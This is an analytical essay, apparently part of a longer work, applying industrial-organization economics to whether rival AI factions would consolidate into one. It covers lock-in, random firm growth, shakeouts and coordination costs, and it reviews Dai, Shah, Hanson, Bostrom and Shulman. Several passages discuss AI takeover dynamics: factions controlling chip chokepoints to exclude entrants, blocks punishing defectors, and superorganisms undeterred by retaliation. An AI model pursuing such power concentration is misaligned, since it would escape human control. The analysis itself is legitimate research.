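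Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, adds that QWERTY suited the machines of its time. Early typewriters jammed when a typist struck neighbouring typebars (the arms that carry the letters) in quick succession. By Kay's count, typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on a Remington typewriter of 1896 would have required this 158 times with QWERTY, 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one. So QWERTY probably owed its early success to more than luck, though this advantage disappeared once typewriters stopped jamming.

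Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about quality, and QWERTY is poor evidence that markets choose bad products. But it is still a clear case of a market that settled on one standard and kept it for over a century. In the model, David thought that Dvorak's advantage q was large but smaller than n − t, while Liebowitz and Margolis thought it was close to zero, and in either case nobody switches. Whether several AI factions would end as one depends more on whether a winner lasts than on whether it was the best candidate.

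### Networks among AI factions

A shared technical standard is the closest counterpart to a keyboard. Factions that exchange data, software or components would gain from using the same formats, and their goals would hardly affect which format they preferred. With t so low, standards would probably tip. But several factions could still coexist under one standard, just as several makers of rival typewriters adopted QWERTY and went on to succeed. The danger arises if one faction controls the standard and can exclude others from it, as AT&T obstructed its competitors' access to local telephone lines.

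Adapters would slow tipping more among AI factions than in most markets, because capable AI systems could write translation software quickly and with little effort. Agreements would do less to slow it. Margolis and Liebowitz argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the problems economists attribute to network effects, but factions with no court above them would need another way to enforce those contracts.

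Trade is another possible network, since a faction with many trading partners can offer a newcomer more than an isolated one can. Multi-homing should carry over well here, because selling to one faction does not usually prevent selling to another. Tipping would become more likely if the largest faction refused to deal with anyone who traded with its rivals. Trade also depends more on particular partners than on their total number. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, makes a similar point about railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a line when more of its connecting lines use it. Dependence on particular partners could produce several regional networks instead of one.

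Alliances are the most dangerous case. If members of a larger bloc are safer, every new member gives outsiders another reason to join. Some writers have described protection as a network industry. Here n is the value of safety and t is what a faction loses by supporting a bloc with different goals. Large differences in goals would slow tipping, but fear of destruction could outweigh them. Multi-homing also largely fails to slow tipping, because a faction can't fight on both sides of a war.

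The model also assumes a great many users, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Suppose instead that there are five equal factions, three in one bloc and two in the other. A member of the smaller bloc would go from one ally to three by switching, while a member of the larger bloc would have two allies either way. The larger bloc therefore gives outsiders a strong reason to join but gives its own members no comparable reason to stay, and a single defection could reverse the lead. Factions might also switch together. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that firms with complete information and identical preferences never get stuck with an inferior standard. Rival factions would have neither complete information nor identical preferences, although good communication might help them coordinate.

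A larger bloc may also threaten those who join it. Katz and Shapiro found that a monopolist can earn less than it would with a competitor, because customers expect it to charge high prices, which would keep its network small. It would earn more if customers believed a promise to serve more people, but they wouldn't. Similarly, a faction might refuse to join a bloc that could turn on its own members after winning. Dividing the spoils among more members would also make joining less attractive, much as congestion makes a network less attractive.

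If a bloc did come to dominate, it would be harder to displace than a dominant firm in a market. DTB took eight years to win Bund futures trading from LIFFE, which could defend itself only with fees, marketing and new products. A dominant bloc could attack a rival as soon as the rival began to attract members, and could punish any of its own members that tried to leave.

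## Random growth, entry and exit

Cost advantages and network effects both favour competitors that are already large. But an industry can become concentrated even if size brings no advantage, because some firms have a run of good luck. How concentrated it can become through luck alone depends mainly on whether new firms replace the ones that fail.

### Growth by chance

*Gibrat's law*, which Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931, holds that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. A firm with ten thousand workers is as likely to grow by 5 percent next year as a firm with a hundred. In symbols, a firm of size S grows to g·S, where g is a random number with the same distribution for every firm.

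Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a firm's log size after t years is its starting log size plus t random terms. If the terms are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their sum has standard deviation σ√t. Under the law, the spread of log sizes among firms that started equal therefore grows without limit.

Suppose a large number of firms start at equal size, none enters or leaves, and σ is 0.2, so a firm's growth in a typical year is about 20 percent above or below the average. Their sizes approach a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of size follow a bell curve, and concentration rises as follows.

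| Years | Share held by the largest 1% of firms | Median firm as a percentage of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 25 | 9% | 61% |
| 50 | 18% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% |
| 225 | 75% | 1% |
| 400 | 95% | 0.03% |

The firms at the top after a century are no better run than the rest, and no more likely to grow quickly the following year. The median firm falls behind because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A firm that grows 20 percent and then shrinks 20 percent ends up at 96 percent of its original size.

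With only two firms, Gibrat's law produces long periods in which one has almost the whole market, but no final winner. The logarithm of the ratio between their sizes follows a random walk with no trend, which always returns to zero eventually. A firm with a thousandth of its rival's sales can therefore still catch up, although it may take a very long time.

### When zero is permanent

The lead eventually stops changing hands if a firm can fail permanently. Suppose two rivals hold 60 and 40 percent of a market. In each round, a fair coin toss determines which rival takes one percentage point from the other, and a rival that falls to zero never returns. As in Arthur's model of two technologies, one side is certain to win eventually.

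Because the coin is fair, the larger rival's expected share stays at 60 percent however many rounds they play. Its final share must be either 100 percent or zero, and those outcomes average 60 percent only if it wins with probability 0.6. By the same reasoning, each of five equal rivals wins with probability 0.2.

The HHI shows how long this takes. If shares of *a* and *b* become *a* + 1 and *b* − 1, the sum of their squares changes by 2*a* − 2*b* + 2. If the point moves the other way, the sum changes by 2*b* − 2*a* + 2. The index therefore rises by an average of 2 per round. A 60–40 market starts at 5,200 and ends at 10,000, so the contest lasts 4,800/2 = 2,400 rounds on average. Five equal rivals start at 2,000 and need an average of 4,000 rounds, if each round moves one point between two survivors. If five points change hands at a time, the index rises by an average of 50 per round and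 the 60–40 contest lasts an average of only 96 rounds.

For AI factions, the steps might be research breakthroughs, accidents or lost contracts. In the model of network effects, strong differences in taste pulled an uneven market back towards an even split, but nothing does so in this model. Several equally able factions could still be reduced to one if their fortunes varied enough and no new factions appeared.

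### A floor on size

A minimum size can be enough to stop concentration from rising. Gabaix (1999), in *Zipf's Law for Cities*, studied cities that grow according to Gibrat's law but can't shrink below some minimum size. The equivalent for firms is an industry where a small firm that fails is replaced by a new one of about the same size.

With such a floor, the distribution of sizes settles into a *power law*. The probability that a randomly chosen city is larger than S is

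(S_min/S)^ζ, with ζ = 1/(1 − S_min/S̄),

where S_min is the floor and S̄ is the average size. The formula for ζ follows from the average, which for a power law equals S_min·ζ/(ζ − 1). Setting this equal to S̄ and solving for ζ gives the result. If the floor is very low, ζ is close to 1, a case known as *Zipf's law*, and doubling S then halves the number of cities above it.

Gabaix uses an example to show why such a distribution can last. In each period, a city's share of the population doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3, so its expected share is unchanged. Suppose that 100 cities are of a certain size, 200 are half as large and 50 are twice as large. All 100 will change size, but about 67 of the smaller cities will double and about 33 of the larger ones will halve, replacing them.

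A floor stops concentration from rising, but perhaps only once concentration is very high. Under a power law, the largest 1 percent hold a share equal to 0.01^(S_min/S̄).

| Floor as a share of average size | Exponent ζ | Share held by the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 40% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 63% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 95% |

With a floor on firm size at 1 percent of the average, the industry becomes about as concentrated as it would after 400 years of random growth without a floor. But concentration then stops increasing, and the smallest firms still have a chance of rising.

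Newcomers have little effect on the largest sizes unless there are very many of them. Gabaix shows that ζ stays at 1 as long as the number of cities grows no faster than the existing cities. If it grows faster, ζ rises and the largest cities have a smaller share of the total. For example, when existing cities grow by 2 percent a year with σ at 0.2, and the number of cities grows by 4 percent, ζ is √2, or about 1.41. *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions* (2008) extends the analysis to firms that are founded and fail at random times, and shows that failures do not destroy the pattern.

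The formulas describe large populations, so they are only a rough guide to a handful of factions. Under Zipf's law the second-largest city averages half the size of the largest, but Gabaix puts the standard deviation of that ratio at 0.29, so the two may well be almost equal. If five factions had sizes in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the largest would have 44 percent of the total and the HHI would be about 2,800.

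### The sizes of American firms

In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) tested the pattern on 1997 census data covering about 5.5 million American firms. Earlier work had found a log-normal distribution using a database of publicly traded companies, which leaves out nearly all small firms. Axtell sorted the firms with employees into size classes, each three times as large as the one before, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which gave an estimate for ζ of 1.008 (standard error 0.040). Measuring size by revenue instead gave 1.039, and data for 1992 gave similar results.

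In Axtell's counts, 14,903 firms had between 365 and 1,093 employees, 4,909 were in the next size class and 1,657 in the one after that, so the number of firms fell by about two-thirds each time size tripled. The pattern holds less well among the smallest firms, where more had two to four employees than had one. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023), in *Heavy tailed but not Zipf*, used confidential census data and found that a log-normal distribution fits better, and that a combination of a log-normal and a power law with a different exponent fits better still.

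Kondo and colleagues had the more detailed data, so Zipf's law is probably best treated as an approximation. A good fit also doesn't prove that firms grow as the theory assumes. In *Firm Sizes*, Axtell (2006) compared a standard random-growth model with the histories of actual firms and found that the firms' sizes fluctuate quite differently from the model's. Larger firms are also less likely to fail, which Gibrat's law doesn't allow for.

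The evidence that firms keep being replaced is firmer. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) cites data from ten rich countries in the early 1990s. In most of them, the firms that opened or closed each year amounted to 15 to 20 percent of the total. These figures describe whole economies, however, and a country with millions of firms and constant turnover can still have industries where firms are rarely replaced.

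### Shakeouts

Many industries go through a *shakeout*, in which most producers disappear while the market continues to grow. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper 2001) traces the shakeout among American carmakers, using a list of every make of car sold commercially in the United States from 1895 to 1966. In 1907 alone, 82 firms entered the industry, and by 1909 it had 272 firms. Entry then fell to about 15 firms a year between 1911 and 1922, and only 15 more entered in the next 44 years. By 1941, nine carmakers were left. Ford and General Motors made 38 percent of the industry's cars in 1911 and over 60 percent in the 1920s. With Chrysler, they made over 80 percent after 1930.

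In Klepper's explanation, firms do research to lower the cost of each car. An improvement that saves $10 per car is worth $1 million a year to a firm that makes 100,000 cars a year, but only $10,000 to a firm that makes 1,000. Larger firms therefore spend more on research, earn more on each car and expand, which pushes down the price. Eventually the price is too low for even a very capable newcomer to enter profitably. The existing firms keep expanding, and the price falls below the costs of the weakest, which close. Firms that entered early have had longer to grow, so they tend to survive.

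Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost. Klepper also explains the timing. In his account, new firms can enter the industry at first, but entry later stops while exits continue, so the number of firms starts to fall.

The tyre industry had a sharper shakeout. Buenstorf and Klepper count 157 American producers in 1917 in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*. Another 249 entered by 1922, when the number of producers peaked at 278. It fell to 122 by 1929, although output grew strongly, and to 49 by 1950. On average, 7.6 percent of producers left each year between 1905 and 1922, and 19.7 percent between 1922 and 1930. The four leading companies had 79 percent of the market in 1931.

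Buenstorf and Klepper attribute both the rush of entry and the shakeout to the cord tyre, a stronger design that needed its own machinery. Cord tyres made up 10 percent of sales in 1917, nearly half by 1922, and almost the whole market by 1925. Newcomers could win customers whose existing supplier did not yet make them. But the large producers had more customers to move to the new design and more reason to improve it, and over 56 percent of the firms that entered between 1917 and 1922 were gone within five years. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald instead attribute both the entry and the shakeout to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine that dates from 1916, and argue that firms left because they failed to adopt new technology.

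A long rise in the number of firms is therefore weak evidence that an industry will stay open. Buenstorf and Klepper report that the number of American laser producers rose for 35 years and then halved within ten. But the shakeouts in cars and tyres both stopped well before only one firm remained, leaving a small group of leaders that later entrants could still challenge. *From tail fins to hybrids* describes how Detroit's carmakers later lost nearly half of the market they had dominated, as foreign producers entered.

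Those foreign companies had grown in markets that the American shakeout did not affect. AI factions that operated worldwide might leave no place outside their reach where a future rival could grow.

### A century of rising concentration

Large firms' share of the American economy has grown over the long run. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) assembled tax statistics on American corporations from 1918 to 2018. Since the early 1930s, the share of corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations has risen from 70 to 97 percent, and that of the largest 0.1 percent from 47 to 88 percent. The increase came mainly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mainly afterward in services, retail and wholesale trade.

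An influx of tiny companies could produce part of this increase, because it raises the number of firms in the top 1 percent. Kwon and colleagues therefore also compared the largest 1 percent with the largest 10 percent, and found the same trend. In *Business Concentration around the World*, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) found similar increases in other rich countries. In six countries including the United States, the top 1 percent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 percent in the 2010s. The largest 1 percent of employers, however, had roughly half of all workers throughout the twentieth century.

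A steady rise over a century does not fit a random-growth model with a fixed minimum firm size, because concentration in that model settles at a stable level. The rise could mean that large firms have a growing advantage, as Klepper's theory would suggest. But the top share also rises if the minimum size falls. In Gabaix's formula, it rises from 70 to 97 percent when the minimum falls from about 8 percent of the average size to less than 1 percent. So we can't tell from the totals alone whether large firms gained an advantage or it became easier to survive as a small firm.

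Other economists have measured concentration by industry and disagree about whether it has risen. Autor and colleagues (2020) used census data and found that it had risen in most sectors since the early 1980s. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found that it rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Concentration can rise nationally while falling locally when national chains replace local firms. If ten equal towns each have a single grocer that operates nowhere else, the HHI is 10,000 in every town and 1,000 for the country. If two national chains then replace all ten grocers and split every town equally, the HHI falls to 5,000 in each town and rises to 5,000 for the country. Shoppers have more choice than before, although the country has gone from ten grocers to two.

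The definition of a product matters just as much. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, point out that the census puts soda cans and paint cans in one industry and plastic bottles in another, though paint cans are no substitute for soda cans. They used an annual survey of about 25,000 consumers to find which brands people bought, then traced who owned each brand. Across several hundred narrow markets, the median HHI fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019, equivalent to a rise from about 4.2 equal-sized firms to 4.9. When they combined the same markets into broad sectors, concentration rose over the same period. The survey leaves out most goods that businesses sell to each other, so the result applies mainly to consumer products.

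These findings are compatible if large companies have been expanding into each other's markets. Shoppers then see more brands of each product, while fewer companies own the economy's assets. Narrow markets are the better guide for antitrust policy because they show what choices a customer has. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, conclude that the changes in many industries probably reflect competition.

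The broad measures are more relevant to AI factions because decisive power depends on everything a faction controls. Having five factions compete in every activity would add no safety if one of them owned most of the hardware. The long-run record is therefore less reassuring than the falling HHIs of consumer markets, but it shows growing inequality among many firms, not dominance by one. Ma and colleagues note that about half of the revenue of American companies goes to the largest 1,000.

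### Whether new factions could arise

Entry does more to keep several factions in existence than its frequency might suggest. Suppose there are five factions, each has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, and the contest ends when only one is left, as Hoffman assumes. The average length of the contest depends on how often a new faction appears.

| A new faction appears, on average | Average time until one is left |
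|---|---|
| Never | 64 years |
| Every 20 years | 144 years |
| Every 10 years | 473 years |
| Every 5 years | about 14,100 years |

Four failures leave only one faction if no new ones enter. With entry, failures have to outpace arrivals until only one faction is left, which quickly becomes unlikely as arrivals become more frequent. The model assumes that failures are independent. If one faction were eliminating the others, their failures would come close together, and all of these times would be far too long.

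The argument that markets stay plural therefore depends largely on entry, and it applies to AI factions only if new ones can get computing power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI at each stage of the supply chain. Cloud computing scored 1,410, about what seven equal firms would produce, so a newcomer refused by one provider could try others. But high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, scored 4,174, and the advanced packaging of chips scored 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips scored 10,000 because a single company makes them.

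Akimitsu argues that the danger at such a chokepoint is losing the supply, since a higher price for one input adds little to the cost of the final product. A faction that controlled a chokepoint could keep out newcomers just by refusing to sell to them. In an ordinary market this would mean giving up revenue, which is one reason companies often supply their own competitors. But a faction might accept that loss if it expected a newcomer to become a dangerous rival. The established factions might even agree on this while opposing each other in everything else.

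Better algorithms could let entrants get around the barrier by doing more with less hardware. This would lower the minimum size at which a faction can operate, but established factions could run the same algorithms on far more machines. As with the cord tyre, the opportunity to enter might not last long.

New factions could also split off from old ones. Klepper found that employees of successful carmakers founded many of the firms that made Detroit the centre of the industry, and that a large number of these firms came from four early entrants there. A group of AI copies that broke away would similarly inherit its parent's abilities, and might keep control of the machines it ran on. But employees leave to start companies because they have ambitions of their own. Copies that shared the same goals would have no such motive, so more cohesive factions would produce fewer new ones.

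Failure might be less final for an AI faction than for a firm. When a company closes, its staff scatter and its working knowledge is soon lost, but a stored copy of an AI system could resume years later with its abilities intact. A surviving faction would have to find every copy to be sure of preventing this. Still, a stored copy can do nothing until somebody runs it, so if the surviving factions controlled all the large computers, one of them would have to agree to run it.

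## Coordination costs as a limit on size, and whether AI removes them

Luck, research spending and network effects can put one firm ahead, but they don't explain why it stops growing before it owns everything. Economists usually attribute this to *coordination costs*, meaning what an organization spends or loses in getting its parts to work toward the same goal. These costs eventually outweigh the gains from growth. Some writers on AI expect them to fall so far that they no longer limit an organization's size.

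### Making and buying

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate production, and answered that using a market has costs. A carmaker that buys its door handles has to find out what they should cost, negotiate a contract, and settle in advance what the supplier will do in circumstances nobody can foresee. If it makes the handles itself, it signs one broad contract with each employee, who agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

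That raises the question of why one big firm does not produce everything. Coase's main reasons were that each additional activity may cost more to manage than the last, and that managers with more to oversee may put more resources to the wrong use. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

Suppose a firm spends 8 on searching and contracting for each component it buys, while managing production costs 1 for the first component it makes, 2 for the second, and so on. The firm makes eight components and buys the rest. If a new technology halves the cost of management, the firm makes sixteen. But if it also halves the cost of searching and contracting, the firm again makes eight. Coase made this point about the telephone, which helped managers supervise distant workshops but also helped buyers deal with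 distant suppliers. AI could similarly write and monitor contracts as well as run departments, so it would enlarge firms only if it cut the cost of management by a larger proportion than the cost of contracting.

### Loss of control

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled one reason larger firms are harder to manage. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm needs more layers of management, and each layer distorts some of the information that passes through it.

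In a hypothetical firm, every manager supervises ten people, and a fixed fraction of each instruction survives each step down. With 1,000 workers, there are three steps from top to bottom. If 90 percent survives each step, only 73 percent of the workers' effort goes toward what the top manager intended. If the firm also has a fixed cost of 1,000 and pays each worker 1, the cost of a unit of useful work, excluding managers' pay, is as follows:

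| Workers | 90% survives each step | 99% survives | 100% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 | 2.061 | 2.000 |
| 10,000 | **1.68** | 1.145 | 1.100 |
| 100,000 | 1.71 | **1.062** | 1.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.88 | 1.063 | 1.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.09 | 1.073 | **1.000** |

Better communication raises the most efficient size tenfold, and perfect communication removes the limit. But in the last column, growing from 100,000 workers to ten million cuts costs by only about 1 percent, so a firm with no coordination costs could grow indefinitely without gaining much advantage over a smaller one.

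### Why a merged firm can't just copy two separate ones

Loss of control does not fully explain the limit on firm size, because a large firm could leave its parts alone. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson describes a firm that buys its supplier and lets it carry on as before, stepping in only when coordination would produce a gain. The merged firm would never do worse than the two separate ones and would sometimes do better. By repeating this step, one firm could take over the whole economy.

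Williamson calls the stepping in *selective intervention*, and argues that it fails because it depends on four promises:

1. The buyer will let the supplier's managers keep what their division earns.
2. Those managers will take proper care of equipment they no longer own.
3. The buyer will intervene only when there is a net gain.
4. The buyer will report that gain honestly and share it as agreed.

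None of these promises is self-enforcing. The buyer controls the accounts and can shift profits by changing the prices that divisions charge each other. Careless maintenance shows up late and is hard to prove. The supplier's managers foresee all this and don't work as hard as they did as owners, and office politics adds further losses. Williamson (2009) argues in *The limits of firms* that lost economies of scale can't be the basic explanation for limits on firm size, because a new owner could tell the supplier to keep serving its other customers.

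Economists have not settled on this account. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, contrasts it with Kenneth Arrow's, which stresses how information flows inside a firm, and prefers Ludwig von Mises's. Mises argued that planners need market prices to calculate what resources are worth, and a firm that owned every stage of production would have no outside prices to use. The choice between these explanations matters for AI because shared goals would make Williamson's four promises easy to keep but would do much less to improve the flow of information or make up for missing prices.

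### Dai's argument

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The argument goes as follows:

1. Many industries have large economies of scale, which come from fixed costs, network effects and the gains when monopolies in different industries merge.
2. Coordination costs among humans rise faster than the number of people involved, so companies grow to a certain size and stop.
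3. Most of those costs come from differences in values. People hide information, shirk, monitor each other and spend effort on looking good.
4. Copies of one AGI would have the same values, or could all be loyal to the same person, so a company staffed by them would avoid nearly all such costs.
5. Such companies could grow far larger, and the most efficient arrangement might be for copies of one AGI to run the entire economy.
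6. A country that foresaw this could put all its productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

Merging monopolies in the first step raises their combined profit. Suppose customers buy 12 − P units at price P, one monopolist makes an essential part at no cost, and another turns it into the final product at no further cost. Each adds its own markup. The first charges 6 for the part, the second charges 9 for the product, and together they earn 27 from 3 sales. A single owner would charge customers only 6, sell 6 units and earn 36.

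*Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005) gives some reason to doubt that scale matters as much as the first step implies. It cites evidence that firms of very different sizes are about equally efficient in many industries, and that American manufacturing is considerably more concentrated than economies of scale require. Dai could reply that firms of different sizes look equally efficient because coordination costs cancel out economies of scale, so removing those costs would make larger firms more efficient. The evidence fits either reading, but it does suggest that nobody should infer large hidden economies of scale merely from the size of today's firms.

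### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for AGI systems that reliably try to do what a particular person wants, but raised several objections in the comments. The first was about communication. In Shah's experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for any employee to understand, not that employees' goals conflicted with the company's. Perfectly loyal workers would therefore have the same problem.

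Dai answered with Robin Hanson's idea that a company could run each division as if it were a separate business, under a chief executive who looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This is selective intervention, which Williamson thought human firms couldn't manage. But copies with the same goals would have no reason to break any of the four promises. Dai's new point is that AI doesn't need to make central planning easy if it can make a hands-off owner trustworthy.

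Shah replied that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so nobody would learn which of them did their jobs badly. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts for each division, so that the owner could close any that lost money. Shah pointed out that if each division became the only producer in its field, the owner would have no alternative to turn to. Mises's problem arises here too, since a division's accounts are informative only if the prices in them are. Shah guessed that the effect was small, and came to agree that conflicts of interest cost firms much more than other coordination problems do. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that other factors also impede coordination but had not listed them.

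They also disagreed about the sixth step. Shah expected antitrust law and democratic politics to keep restraining large companies, and saw more danger in a government that gained power while its people lost control over it. He also asked what eliminates a less efficient country if nobody attacks it. Dai conceded that such a country would survive, but thought it would keep falling behind in resources and bargaining power. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, and admitted this was a warning about predicting the future from theory.

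Shah's argument on this last point is stronger if conquest is impossible, because a more efficient AI faction then gains a growing share of the world's resources without eliminating its rivals. If conquest is possible, a faction can turn a lead in production into a lead in weapons, and both writers agreed that military competition would push countries toward centralization.

### Superorganisms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bureaucracy and conflicts of interest offset economies of scale in human organizations, but the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. Such a system would also keep secrets better, since it would have "no disgruntled employees" for rivals to poach or bribe. Bostrom treats this in chapter 11, under the heading "Superorganisms and scale economies", as one way in which a world with several AI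 powers could later come under a single one. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to that chapter, cautions that the book's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes does not reflect a consensus that they are unlikely.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes the idea in more detail for emulations, which are software copies of human brains. A *superorganism* is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try thousands of training methods on different copies and keep only the most successful.

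Shulman extends the argument to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. For people who care about their own lives, the attack would be a disaster. A superorganism could replace its losses with new copies once it had rebuilt the hardware, so the same retaliation might not deter it. Unlike the savings on management, this advantage has no counterpart among firms.

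Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values make coordination easier but don't guarantee it. Values tend to be more unified within one organism's brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or a firm than across a nation or the world. He added that emulations could get most of the gains Shulman describes through property rights and contracts. For example, a copy could agree before it starts running to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than people do, but saw no reason to expect civilization-wide ones.

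The reply is convincing for a society with working courts. Contracts are an easy substitute for shared values only if somebody enforces them, and Hanson himself notes that emulations would need property rights to avoid theft and enslavement by copies of other emulations. Factions with no state above them would have to protect those rights themselves.

### Hanson and separate services

Hanson's broader case goes back to late 2008, when he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, but Hanson thought it unlikely because innovation is rarely so "lumpy". Progress usually comes from many small improvements in many places, and seldom from one large advance that a single project can keep to itself.

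In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson extends the argument from innovations to tasks, drawing on the engineer Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, which separate firms may supply, such as translating, planning, testing software or checking what a user wants. Services would also do the work of improving AI, so no system would have to improve itself. Because each service would have a narrow job, it would have little reason to seize power to do it.

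Hanson argues that this fits the record of business. Firms tend to make something themselves when it needs close coordination with their central decisions, or when a workable contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. People have long overestimated how large firms would become, and novice programmers similarly overestimate how easily they can build large systems without much internal structure. Hanson complains that writers on AI risk treat the records of both business and programming as irrelevant.

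Drexler's critics reply that unified systems may work better. Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive first and a single general agent to overtake them later at most tasks. Another critic argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that services which need similar abilities would be more efficient to combine. Peter McCluskey, who was only mildly persuaded by Drexler, considered a project to cure cancer. If humans had to break it into narrow goals and check each one, the cure might come hours or months later than it would from a single agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which such a delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but this one came close enough to worry him.

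Developments since 2019 favour the critics on the design of AI systems. General-purpose language models now translate, write programs and answer questions, which used to require separate systems. But several companies can each train such a model and run many copies of it for customers with opposing aims. These developments therefore weaken Hanson's argument about services more than his argument about innovation, which concerns whether one developer can get far ahead of the others.

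Dai's argument also applies to services. Services with different goals will face the same conflicts of interest as separate firms, and Dai expects a unified agent with equal resources to improve itself faster. That advantage depends on how much of the coordination costs come from conflicting goals.

### Costs that remain when goals are the same

Some information is hard to share even between parties who trust each other completely. An AI copy running a factory learns thousands of details about its machines, and a copy running a port learns thousands about its ships. If every copy had to tell every other copy what it knew, 10 copies would need 45 channels and 1,000 copies would need 499,500. A hierarchy needs far fewer, but each layer has to summarize what it passes on and leave something out, even if no copy deliberately distorts anything.

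An organization can avoid some coordination work by using prices. Williamson contrasts the kind of adaptation Friedrich Hayek emphasized, in which people respond separately to price changes, with the kind the business executive Chester Barnard emphasized, which managers plan together. A single AI could use both by letting its copies trade with each other at internal prices, while remaining one faction. Since the copies would report their costs truthfully, these prices might be better than those of a human firm.

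Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each copy's estimate of some quantity has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ρ is 0.5, a hundred copies have an error variance of 0.505σ², slightly worse than the 0.5σ² of two independent judges. Adding more copies can never do better than the two judges. When firms are separate, a bad idea ruins only those that adopt it, but an AI running the whole economy could adopt it everywhere at once. This would make a large faction more fragile, though smaller rivals could benefit only if they did not share the error.

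An AI could deliberately keep different versions of itself to catch such mistakes, but their values might also diverge. *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that the values of parts of a large system may change as those parts adapt to different circumstances, and that finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of resources. *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023) also expects the copies of a self-replicating AGI to diverge as they adapt to different niches. If a million copies each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of abandoning the original goals, about ten would do so every year.

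Shulman proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one before it has time to drift. This also erases whatever the copy has learned on the job. Keeping those lessons would mean merging the experience of many specialists into one mind, which Hanson doubts can be done easily. An organization that kept using the copy with the best average performance might do worse at each task than one that used a specialist for each. Dai thinks this is a serious problem for emulations, which must start from particular human minds, but he thinks copies of an AGI could probably specialize while keeping the same values.

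The disagreement depends on whether an AI's values can be separated from the rest of its mind. If they can, a copy could learn a new trade while its goals stayed fixed, much as a program can load new data without changing its code. Hanson thinks it far from obvious that values can be separated this way, and according to a comment in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, Shulman's argument would fail if they can't. Another comment there is that a large power can tolerate some drift as long as the rebels are few or weak. Ten disloyal copies in a million would matter little if each controlled little hardware, but a great deal if one of them ran the weapons.

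### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure these costs by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team of agents. The agents in a team have no careers or profits to protect, so any loss from working together comes mostly from causes other than conflicting interests.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents talked to each other as equals, and the fourth combined a leader with direct discussion. The researchers tested 180 combinations of team, language model and task, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same limit on the total text they could process.

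The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a leader scored 80.9 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, and the gains tended to vanish once that agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time.

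Teams also amplified errors, by 17.2 times compared with a single agent when the agents worked separately and by 4.4 times when a leader checked their work. The number of exchanges grew with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team about tripled its communication. Dai had attributed this faster-than-proportional growth mainly to conflicts of interest, but here it occurred without them.

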